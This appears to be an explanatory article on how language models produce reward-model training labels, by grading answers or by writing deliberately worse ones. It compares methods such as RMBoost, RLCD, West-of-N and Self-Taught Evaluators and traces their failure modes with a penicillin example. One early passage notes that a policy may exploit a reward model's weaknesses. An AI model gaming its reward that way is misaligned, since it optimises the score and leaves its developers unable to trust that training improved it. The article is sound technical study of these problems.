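# Language-model grades and deliberately worse answers as reward labels: how reliable they are and how they fail

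## How grades and worse answers become reward labels

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate example answers that people have written. In a later stage, the model produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The score usually comes from a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number for the answer's quality. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

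A reward model learns from labels, and a typical label records that one answer to a question is better than another. People wrote the first large sets of these labels. Language models now produce many of them, called synthetic labels, either by grading existing answers or by writing a deliberately worse answer to pair with another, so that nobody has to judge which is better. Synthetic labels save a great deal of money and time, but a language model can overlook a false date in a fluent answer, and the reward model then learns to score such answers as if nothing were wrong.

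### What a reward model is for

Nobody can write down a formula for a good explanation, and ideal answers written by hand are expensive, but comparing answers is easier. People who would struggle to write the ideal reply can often tell which of two replies is better, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a rater who doesn't know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still confidently pick the more accurate of two answers.

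The standard procedure follows Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), whose *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. For the reward model, the team took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They trained this model on the rankings and then trained the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

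$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

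An example makes the labels concrete. The question is "Who discovered penicillin, where, and when?", and there are four answers.

| Answer | Text | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London. | Nothing |
| B | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938 at St Mary's Hospital in London. | One wrong date |
| C | Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1908 at a hospital in Paris. | Several errors |
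| D | Penicillin kills bacteria by interfering with their cell walls. Some people are allergic to it. | True, but off the point |

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It says that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r(A) - r(B)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

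The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training works on pairs. The better member of each pair, according to its label, is the chosen answer and the other is the rejected answer. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_{\mathrm{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\mathrm{rejected}})\right)$$

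Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. If A is labeled better, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. The loss formula doesn't account for whether a label is correct, so if B is wrongly labeled better, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two rewards in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly.

The formula also has no zero point. Adding 100 to the reward of all four answers changes none of the differences, probabilities or losses. One could even add 100 for the penicillin question and subtract 50 for the next one, because training never compares answers to different questions. A reward of 2 on its own therefore doesn't mean that an answer is correct or even acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that using a reward as a confidence level requires a further calibration step.

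Developers set the zero point of a reward scale by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes another convention, which subtracts the reward of a baseline answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference is the log odds that a rater would prefer the new answer to the baseline. Neither convention makes the reward a measure of whether an answer is true, because zero means only that the answer is about as good as what a contractor wrote or level with the baseline, which may itself contain a mistake.

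The lack of a fixed zero for rewards does little harm to policy training in principle, because adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Sun and Shen (2024) go further in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and argue that a reward model only has to keep answers in the right order. That seems right when the reward is used to pick the best of several finished answers, but less clearly so for the penalised objective above. There, doubling every gap between rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the policy will drift further for the same preference.

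The label on a pair ranks the two answers but doesn't show that either is acceptable. "B is better than C" can be a true and useful label even when B is factually wrong.

### How models came to write the labels

The practice of taking such labels from a model goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The probabilities the model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words became the label. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled this way and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people.

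The original use was therefore narrow and fairly favourable for a model, because a grader can see much of what makes a reply harmful just by reading it. To judge answer B, however, a grader has to know the year of Fleming's discovery or look it up.

Bai and colleagues made the change partly because they expected model labels to be more efficient to collect than human ones. They could also change the training goal by rewriting a principle and running the model again, without a new round of human labelling. And they thought a short list of principles would be easier to inspect than tens of thousands of individual human choices.

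Volume became the main attraction once groups outside the large companies took up the idea. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset, because human labelling was too slow and expensive for such groups. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored the answers. This produced 340,025 pairs. The largest human-labelled set in their comparison had 118,263, and OpenAI's set of web-based question answering had 19,578. They expected the labels to improve as grading models improved, and listed as a limitation that the dataset's construction assumes GPT-4 can imitate human annotators and judge fairly.

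### Two routes to a synthetic label

In the grading route, a language model, called the grader, scores or compares answers that have already been written. The literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt together so that it would apply one standard to them. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score means, and had to give a reason for each score. When they trained a reward model on these scores, the researchers averaged each answer's four scores.

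The other route is to choose the label first and then have a model make an existing answer worse to match it. For the penicillin question, the developer would start from A and ask for a version with one date changed, a version with several errors and a version that misses the question. This produces the degraded answers B, C and D, and a ranking from best to worst, without any grading. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), at Google and Emory University, used a method of this type in *RMBoost*. They first chose a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and then had a model rewrite an existing answer to fit it. In other methods, the worse answer comes from a weaker model or from a prompt that asks for a bad answer.

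Shen and colleagues describe the choice between the routes as a trade-off. Grading uses the kind of answers the policy will produce, but the labels contain errors, especially where the grader has to weigh several qualities at once. Construction reduces label errors, but the spoiled answers may not resemble the mistakes models make by themselves. The case for construction assumes that models are good at making an answer worse when told to. It also depends on the quality of the original answer. If A had contained the wrong year from the start, it would still be the chosen answer in all of its pairs, because nobody checked it.

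Here are the six pairs that the four answers form, labelled in three ways. The grades are invented for illustration, on a scale from 1 to 10. A careful grader gives A, B, C and D the grades 9, 6, 2 and 3. A grader that misses the date gives B a 9 and grades the others the same.

| Pair | Careful grader | Grader that misses the date | Order by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, by 3 | Tie | A |
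| A and C | A, by 7 | A, by 7 | A |
| A and D | A, by 6 | A, by 6 | A |
| B and C | B, by 4 | B, by 7 | B |
| B and D | B, by 3 | B, by 6 | B |
| C and D | D, by 1 | D, by 1 | C |

The routes rank the last pair, C and D, differently, and it is hard to say which ranking is right. D is off topic but entirely true, so a grader that counts truthfulness may well rank it above C. A developer who ranks off-topic answers last is making a decision about values as well as facts.

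The pair of A and B matters most because it is the only one that counts against B. Even when every label is right, B is chosen over C and D. If a grader commits a false pass by marking B as correct, the comparison with A becomes a tie. If the developer then discards ties, B has the same record as A, since both are chosen over C and D and never rejected. The labels from this question would then not train the reward model to prefer 1928 to 1938.

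### Converting grades, rankings and pairs

Datasets come as grades, ranked lists or pairs, and developers convert freely between them. Sorting turns grades into a ranking. Listing every combination turns a ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time so that one sitting would produce many comparisons. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one large set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the loss over them.

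Each of these steps discards information. For answers A to D, the grades 9, 6, 2, 3 and the grades 9, 8, 1, 7 both put A over B, so the pair doesn't show how large the difference was. The absolute level is also lost. C's grade of 2 out of 10 marks it as a bad answer, but the pair "D over C" records only that D is better, so two false answers can form a valid training pair.

Converting pairwise preferences into a ranking, or a ranking into grades, requires assumptions. To build a ranking from pairs, one can count wins or fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a number. Both methods work well only if the preferences are consistent. A grader that sees two answers at a time might prefer B to C for accuracy, C to D for relevance, and D to B because D contains no false statement, and no ranking agrees with all three choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry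 model assumes such cycles don't occur, and that real preferences violate this assumption. Converting a ranking into grades is harder still, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the answers are, so the spacing has to be made up.

Tied pairs are usually dropped before training. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged contractors to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped those pairs. UltraFeedback probably dropped ties too, since six pairs for each of its 63,967 prompts would make 383,802, and the dataset has about 11% fewer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proposes keeping ties by using an extended Bradley-Terry model that gives "no preference" its own probability. It reports gains, though without any human-labelled data that included ties. Keeping ties would not help in the penicillin example, because the tie between A and B is an error, and the extended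 model would learn from it that the two answers are equally good.

The size of the gap can survive in three ways.

- **A threshold.** Shen and colleagues, when they prepared UltraFeedback for their own experiments, took only the best and the worst answer to each prompt and kept the pair if the scores differed by at least 1.5. Such pairs have safer labels. They also leave out the subtle cases: the rule would keep A and C from the example, and the wrong date in B would never appear.
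- **A margin.** Cui and colleagues subtracted a number m, which grows with the difference in grades, from the reward gap inside the loss: −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m). The reward model then has to hold answers with very different grades further apart to reach the same loss. A false pass does extra damage here. When B goes from 6 to 9, its lead over C grows from 4 to 7, and the margin lifts B further.
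- **A soft label.** Bai and colleagues kept the grader's probability instead of rounding it to a plain verdict. For a label of 90% the loss is smallest when the reward gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2; for 60% it is about 0.4.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from plain verdicts when the grader answered at once. When the grader reasoned in writing first, it settled on one option and its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore forced every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which kept the policy from learning extreme responses. So the number attached to a synthetic label may reflect the developer's choice more than the grader's uncertainty.

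### Four meanings of "reliable"

Researchers who call synthetic labels reliable may mean different things. Most often, they mean that the grader picks the same answer as a human rater. This standard is limited because human raters disagree with each other. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed only 72.6% of the time. Later studies often use a measure called kappa to correct such figures for chance agreement.

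Labels that agree with human raters can still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a human labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a contractor and a grader both overlook 1938, their labels agree but are both false. Factual questions need correct labels, and a study of agreement cannot show that labels are correct unless the human raters checked the facts.

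A grader is consistent if it gives the same label when it grades the same pair of answers again or sees them in the opposite order. Cui and colleagues found that SteamSHP, a reward model that reads both answers together, often fails the second test. On one set of human preferences, it picked the preferred answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. Inconsistency this large proves that many labels are wrong, but consistency is much weaker evidence that labels are right, because a grader can miss the same error, such as a wrong date, every time.

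Finally, labels may be reliable in the sense that they train a good model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether a reward model recovers the preferences in its data. The usual intermediate check is a benchmark such as *RewardBench* (2024), which has a fixed set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and measures how often a reward model gives the chosen answer the higher reward.

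*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. One part covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. If a model's scores have no zero point, they can't be tested against a fixed pass mark, and this is the closest alternative.

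The benchmark's factual part itself relies on synthetic labels. Some of the answers come from models told to make subtle factual errors, and two language models then judged the accuracy of each answer. The researchers kept an answer only if both judges agreed, and spot-checked the results, so an error that both judges missed could still enter the benchmark as a correct answer. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can do markedly worse when its reward model comes from a different model family than its own, and they advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model.

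## Ways of writing worse answers on purpose, and how well they train

To build a pair without grading it, a developer needs some other reason to believe that one answer is worse. An early version of this idea comes from robotics. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) describe a method called D-REX in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They trained a program to imitate demonstrations of a task, then recorded it acting with increasing amounts of random noise. They assumed that noisier behaviour was worse, so they could rank the recordings by noise level without anyone comparing them, and they trained a reward function on that ranking.

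Random noise is less useful for text, because a reward model learns little from scrambled words about the errors in fluent answers. Developers of language models have used four other methods: taking the worse answer from a weaker source, telling a model to write an answer that fits a preset label, having a model answer a slightly different question, and generating many answers and keeping the best and the worst. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

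### A weaker source

The simplest way to get a worse answer is to ask a worse model. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, wanted to train an assistant without large numbers of human labels and without copying a commercial chatbot. They used LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released earlier that year. These models only continued text, so the team put example conversations in front of each question to draw out assistant-like answers. Five set-ups answered each question, in this assumed order of quality:

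1. the 30-billion-parameter model with three examples, which the team wrote to encourage longer and more faithful answers
2. the same model with five examples from an existing set
3. the 13-billion model with three of those examples
4. the 7-billion model with three
5. the 7-billion model with one

The order relies on an earlier finding that people tend to prefer answers from larger models and longer prompts. This holds on average but can fail for any single pair. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model may get the facts about Fleming right while the 30-billion-parameter model wrongly writes 1938. Kim and colleagues say that their assumptions are "often wrong" and that the resulting errors made reward model training unstable.

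They therefore added two filters. The first discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know", and kept a pair only if the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one or not unusually short for that question. The second was another reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users vote on answers. The team kept a pair only if this model also scored the chosen answer higher. The final set had 13,000 pairs, out of a possible 100,000 from five answers to each of 10,000 questions.

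The team used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy called ALMoST. Human raters compared it with two similar open models on 80 questions. They preferred ALMoST 55.0% of the time over Alpaca, which was trained on InstructGPT's answers, and about 58% of the time over Dolly-v2, which was trained on human-written answers.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions meant to draw out common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, the reward model picked the true answer 54.8% of the time. The policy scored 31.5% before reinforcement learning and 38.0% after it, while Alpaca scored 19.5%. Training on labels that took no account of truth still moved the policy towards true answers, presumably because larger models with better prompts make fewer mistakes.

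However, the first filter removed admissions of ignorance from the data, so the reward model had no chance to learn when they are appropriate. This may have lowered the policy's score for honesty, which Kim and colleagues connect with expressing uncertainty. The score fell from 65.6% to 62.3% during reinforcement learning, but this could easily be chance, since the benchmark has only 221 questions across all its categories.

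Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the chosen answer doesn't have to be good, because the useful signal is the difference between the two answers. They paired chosen answers from a small model with rejected answers from a still smaller one, and used the pairs to improve a model larger than both. But such pairs can also reward factual errors. If the small model writes answer B from the penicillin example and the smaller one writes C, the pair rewards the wrong date, 1938, even if the larger model would have written 1928 on its own.

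*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to write both answers and changes only the prompt. The model gets each conversation twice, once with a short note in brackets asking for, say, a harmless reply, and once with a note asking for a harmful one. The first reply becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. The team wrote 16 such pairs of notes for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for the quality of story outlines.

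According to Yang and colleagues, the prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality the developer cares about and as little as possible in wording. Keeping the wording similar guards against shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label without making an answer good. For example, if only the bad prompt mentioned brevity, the reward model could learn to reward length.

The main argument for opposed prompts is that two answers to the same prompt are often too similar to grade. In an example from Yang and colleagues' paper, a user wants help ruining someone's reputation, and both ordinary replies go along with it. The grader, LLaMA-7B, gave the replies a 42% and a 58% probability of being the better one. Yang and colleagues found that about 60% of the pairs in the data had an even smaller gap, so most of the grader's labels were close to 50/50.

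The researchers tested the method on LLaMA-7B, with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B writing the training data. They compared it with ordinary grading and with a variant that kept the same pairs of answers but had the grader relabel them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the constructed labels. Each figure is based on 1,000 comparisons.

| Compared with | Model that wrote the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
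|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, labels from a grader | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary pairs, labels from a grader | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Same pairs, relabelled by a grader | 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| Same pairs, relabelled by a grader | 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The relabelling test is the more informative of the two because only the labels differ. LLaMA-7B was much better at writing a bad answer on request than at recognising one afterwards. At 30B this advantage had mostly disappeared, and for story outlines the grader's labels were better. Human raters, who compared 200 pairs of answers for each task, judged the constructed labels more favourably than GPT-4 did. At 30B they rated the method as good as ordinary grading or slightly better.

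Today's graders are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so the results at 7B are now only a weak reason to prefer writing worse answers on purpose over grading in general. It may still be the better method for errors that a grader can't recognise, such as the wrong date in answer B.

The reward models were weak. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs about harmlessness, the one trained on LLaMA-7B's answers to opposed prompts matched the human label 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on grades matched it only 35.6% of the time. For helpfulness, the figures were 64.4% and 60.6%. A reward model that barely beats guessing on human-labelled pairs can evidently still train a policy that GPT-4 strongly prefers, so the win rates in the table are poor evidence that the individual labels were right.

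None of the three tasks tested factual accuracy. The paper's showcase example is a question about what Thomas Edison invented. The original LLaMA-7B names an alkaline battery, while the trained policy writes a long paragraph full of inventions and dates. The second answer is more comprehensive, as Yang and colleagues say, but their labels rewarded correct dates only where the unhelpful answers happened to contain wrong ones.

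Prompting for a good answer and a bad one also doesn't guarantee that the "good" answer is better. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand the instruction, and that the order can also be reversed by chance. It therefore has the same model score both answers afterwards, again with a pair of opposed prompts. The labels then depend on the model's grading, and a model that doesn't know when Fleming discovered penicillin is unlikely to notice a wrong date when it scores the answers.

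### A target label fixed first

With opposed prompts, the model writes the two answers separately, and they may differ in many ways. RMBoost, a method from Shen and colleagues, instead shows the model the first answer and asks for a second one that is better or worse in particular respects. For factual questions, the prompt contained the question, passages from Wikipedia, a reference answer and the first answer. It also listed three aspects of quality: relevance and coherence, factuality, and completeness. To produce a worse answer, the model had to pick a few of these aspects and write one that fell short on them.

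This could well produce answer B from answer A. But the model picks the aspects, so the developer doesn't control how many of the worse answers contain a false statement and how many just leave something out.

The order of the answers depends on models being good at making a text worse on request, and a specific request seems to help. When Shen and colleagues replaced the named aspects with general words such as "bad response", the accuracy of their smallest reward model fell from 67.97% to 63.67% on factual questions and by one to two points on their two other datasets.

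The RMBoost paper compares its method with three other ways of making training data, using Google's PaLM 2-L to generate the data for all four. One of the three, West-of-N, keeps the best and worst of many samples. The table gives the results for QA Feedback, a dataset of long answers to factual questions. Each figure is the share of held-out pairs on which a reward model's choice matched the human label.

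| Training data | Gemini-Nano-1 | Gemini-Nano-2 | PaLM 2-XXS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 63.67 | 67.58 | 70.31 |
| Grading only | 56.25 | 59.38 | 57.81 |
| West-of-N only | 59.38 | 60.55 | 59.38 |
| Opposed prompts only | 60.16 | 61.33 | 60.94 |
| RMBoost only | 61.33 | 60.55 | 64.06 |
| Human labels + grading | 61.33 | 65.23 | 64.06 |
| Human labels + West-of-N | 60.94 | 65.63 | 67.17 |
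| Human labels + opposed prompts | 64.06 | 66.80 | 70.31 |
| Human labels + RMBoost | 67.97 | 68.36 | 75.00 |

No synthetic dataset matched the human labels by itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people also labelled the test pairs, which gives human training data an advantage. Adding grades or West-of-N pairs to the human labels made all three reward models worse than training on human labels alone. RMBoost was the only addition that improved all three.

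RMBoost's lead over opposed prompts is less secure than the paper's summary suggests. When these three reward models were trained only on synthetic data, RMBoost won four of the nine comparisons across the three datasets, lost four and tied one. With the existing labels added, it won eight and tied one.

Nearly all the accuracies for these models are also multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the team scored samples of 256 test pairs. If so, a difference of one point is only two or three pairs. The gains of four or five points on factual questions are encouraging, but the smaller gains mean little.

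Shen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Training on synthetic data has the same effect as training on real data in which some examples count more than others. The weight of each example is

$$\beta = \frac{P_{\mathrm{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{P_{\mathrm{real}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and l is the label. If β were 1 everywhere, the two kinds of training would be equivalent. A wrong label from a grader does great damage by this measure. The label "B is better than A" has a probability near 0 in careful human data, so the denominator is tiny and β becomes very large.

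For RMBoost, the terms for the label cancel if the developer also includes each pair in the reverse order. This leaves

$$\beta = \frac{P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, \mathrm{instruction})}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The ratio β is the probability that the model writes the second answer when told to make the first one worse, divided by the probability that it writes the same answer normally. The argument for writing worse answers on purpose is that this ratio stays closer to 1 than the weights of mislabelled examples do. Shen and colleagues measured β for RMBoost and for opposed prompts, and RMBoost's median was closer to 1.

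However, the derivation assumes that the preset label is true, so it ignores cases where the model fails to make the answer worse. The team's quality check suggests that such cases occur. They had a grader compare the finished pairs and dropped those where its ranking differed from the preset order, which removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs.

It's not clear how many of those pairs really had the wrong label. A grader that wrongly passes answer B may well reject the pair of A and B, and the check would then remove just the kind of subtle error that the method is supposed to supply. Skipping the check lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.97% to 67.41% on factual questions and from 90.23% to 89.06% on UltraFeedback, and didn't change it for summaries.

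*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to grades instead of pairs. GPT-4 received a description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant and wrote one answer for each score. The aim was to train a grader rather than a reward model that outputs only a number. Writing answers at five levels is harder than writing them at two, because the model has to make an answer worse by the right amount. The order is probably least reliable between neighbouring scores.

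### A good answer to a different question

A model told to write a bad answer may write one that is easy to spot because of its clumsy prose or absurd claims. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) avoided this by giving a model a question and a normal answer, and telling it to write a new question that was closely related but different in meaning. The model then answered the new question as well as it could, and they used that answer as the rejected answer to the original question.

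For the penicillin example, the new question might be "Who discovered streptomycin, where, and when?" A good answer would name Albert Schatz, Rutgers University and 1943. That answer is fluent, specific and true, and fails as an answer to the original question only because it answers a different one. The expected order therefore depends on the two questions having different answers.

The purpose was to train a grader that compares two answers and explains its verdict, and Wang and colleagues did not test a scoring reward model. They proceeded as follows:

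1. They selected 20,582 questions that called for reasoning from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote the pairs.
3. A grader produced 15 written verdicts on each pair. The team kept one that agreed with the constructed order, or dropped the pair if none did.
4. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the verdicts they had kept, used the improved grader to write new verdicts, and repeated the process.

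The original Llama model scored 75.4 on RewardBench. Training it on synthetic labels raised the score to 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five. Training the same model on human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset gave a higher score after one round, 85.6, but reached at most 87.0 after several.

The team also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer, keeping the questions and training the same. This raised the grader's score from 75.4 to 80.7. The main recipe, which asks indirectly, scored 83.8, about three points higher.

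The gains were uneven. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the score rose from 58.9 to 84.2. On the reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, it rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, while training on human labels reached 87.8. Many of the hard chat questions come from an earlier test set, LLMBar, where the rejected answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. The grader was trained on the same kind of pair, so the overall score probably overstates how much better it became at judging correctness.

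One of the paper's training examples shows how the order can fail. The question asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers give 35% by the same calculation, but the first calls it a percentage difference and the second a percentage increase. The grader marked both as free of errors, then chose the first because its term was more specific.

The team kept this verdict because it matched the constructed label, so the example trains the grader to justify a preference between two answers of nearly equal quality. Their check could not have caught many such cases, because a pair passes if the grader agrees with the constructed order at least once in 15 attempts. A grader that picks at random would do so more than 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁵). Even if the grader chose the constructed winner only 20% of the time, the pair would pass in 96% of cases. The check removes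 pairs on which the grader disagrees with the label almost every time, and in some of those the label will be right and the grader wrong.

### The best and worst of many samples

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) picked its worse answers from the policy's samples instead of asking for bad ones. The method first trained a base preference model on existing labels. For each new prompt, the policy then generated 64 answers, and the base model compared them in a tournament to find the best and the worst, which became a new training pair. The reward model was trained on an equal mixture of the original and new pairs.

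Strictly speaking, this is a form of grading, but it belongs with the construction methods because the developer makes the ranking more reliable by choosing which answers to pair. A grader that can't rank two average answers may still correctly rank a very good answer above a very bad one.

Pace and colleagues prove a bound on the label errors. Suppose that the base model's probability of preferring one answer to another never differs from the true probability by more than ε. Now take a pair that is perfectly clear, so that its true probability is 1. The base model gives that pair at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the selected pair scores at least as high as any other, so it also gets at least 1 − ε from the base model. The true probability may be lower than the base model's by another ε, and the label is therefore correct with a probability of at least

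$$1 - 2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, at least 80% of the labels are right. But the assumption has to hold for every pair of answers. If people who have checked the date always prefer A to B while the base model gives each answer 50%, then ε is at least 0.5 and the bound guarantees nothing. The base models in the experiments agreed with 67% to 73% of the held-out human labels, so ε seems unlikely to be small for every possible pair.

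The practical results are better than the bound suggests. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 11 billion parameters. The last column is the share of cases in which a separate preference model preferred the reward model's pick from 64 summaries to an ordinary summary.

| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of the selected summary |
|---|---|---|
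| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With two random samples, labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With the best of many samples and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With the best and the worst of 64 samples | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on random pairs labelled by the base model made the reward model slightly worse, because the labels included the base model's mistakes. Using only the responses that the base model scored highest and lowest made the reward model better. Pace and colleagues report that this helped at least as much as adding the other half of the human labels. The gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate.

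The chosen answer can be false even when the pair is ranked correctly. If the base model can't tell whether penicillin was discovered in 1928 or 1938, the answer chosen from 64 may be well written but say 1938, and the rejected one may be garbled. The label would be right, but the base model would never produce a pair that corrects the date.

Picking the top answer from a large pool also favours answers that the base model overrates. Pace and colleagues discuss this risk and saw no sign of it with up to 64 samples, but they measured preferences between whole answers and did not check facts.

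West-of-N beat both grading and opposed prompts in its creators' experiments, but Shen and colleagues found that it did worse than opposed prompts. Each team's own method came first in its own experiments. The teams used different models, prompted the rival methods differently and mixed the data differently, so either result may be right for its setting, but neither shows which method is best in general.

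### Reliable order or realistic errors

For factual questions, the safest way to get a correctly ordered pair is probably to take a verified answer and ask a model to introduce a specific factual error. Shen and colleagues tested something close to this. They used their datasets' example answers as the chosen ones and had the model write only the worse answers. Compared with ordinary RMBoost, accuracy rose from 67.97% to 68.75% on factual questions and from 77.34% to 79.30% on summaries, but fell from 90.23% to 89.45% on UltraFeedback. The variant also takes less computation, because the model writes one answer instead of two. The model still has to introduce a real error rather than just reword the answer.

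The other recipes rely on things that are usually true: large models write better answers than small ones, a request for a harmful reply gets one, and a new question has a new answer. Opposed prompts may rank the two answers in a pair more reliably than RMBoost does. When Shen and colleagues applied the same grader check to both, it rejected less than 5% of the pairs from opposed prompts and 25% of those from RMBoost. They think this is because opposed prompts change one aspect at a time. A low rejection rate could also mean that the bad answers were obviously bad, and the reward model would then learn little from them.

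Realistic errors matter because a reward model has to score the answers that the policy writes. Suppose a policy says in a third of its answers about penicillin that the drug was discovered in 1938, not 1928. A model asked to corrupt a correct answer might change the year to 1975 or replace Fleming with Pasteur. The reward model would learn to reject those answers, but its training data might never include the date error that the policy often makes.

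West-of-N does best here because both answers come from the policy. Pace and colleagues found that the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to write these answers than the ones in the human-labelled dataset, but the likelihood fell as they drew more samples, because the worst of 64 answers is an unusual failure. Small models and weaker prompts also produce real mistakes, but not necessarily ones the policy would make. Answers to a different question are fluent and often entirely true, so they are more useful for teaching relevance than facts. Calculations are an exception, because changing a number in the question usually produces an answer that is wrong for the original question.

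The methods that produce the most realistic errors tend to rely on a grader to find them, and a grader may miss the same errors that the policy makes. An answer key removes this problem. Wang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, and paired a solution that reached the right result with one that did not. The errors were a model's own, and the labels didn't depend on anyone's judgement of the writing. A grader trained on these pairs scored 83.0 on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 81.6 for one trained on answers to modified questions, but its overall score was lower, at 79.3 against 83.5. The method works only for questions with a known answer that a program can check, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

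## Inspecting manufactured rankings for faults

A developer can check constructed pairs for faults before training on them. One way is to have people read and score a sample. Another is to test whether a simple program can distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones using only surface features. Both checks usually cost much less than a training run.

### Pairs in the wrong order

A constructed pair has the wrong order if the edit leaves the degraded answer correct or if the supposedly better answer is false. A model told to put an error into answer A might change "St Mary's Hospital in London" to "a London hospital", which is vaguer but still true.

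*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts the faults in a constructed dataset in detail. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen answer using this list and was told to avoid what was on it when writing the rejected answer. Five people divided up the pairs and scored every answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit to the user's list.

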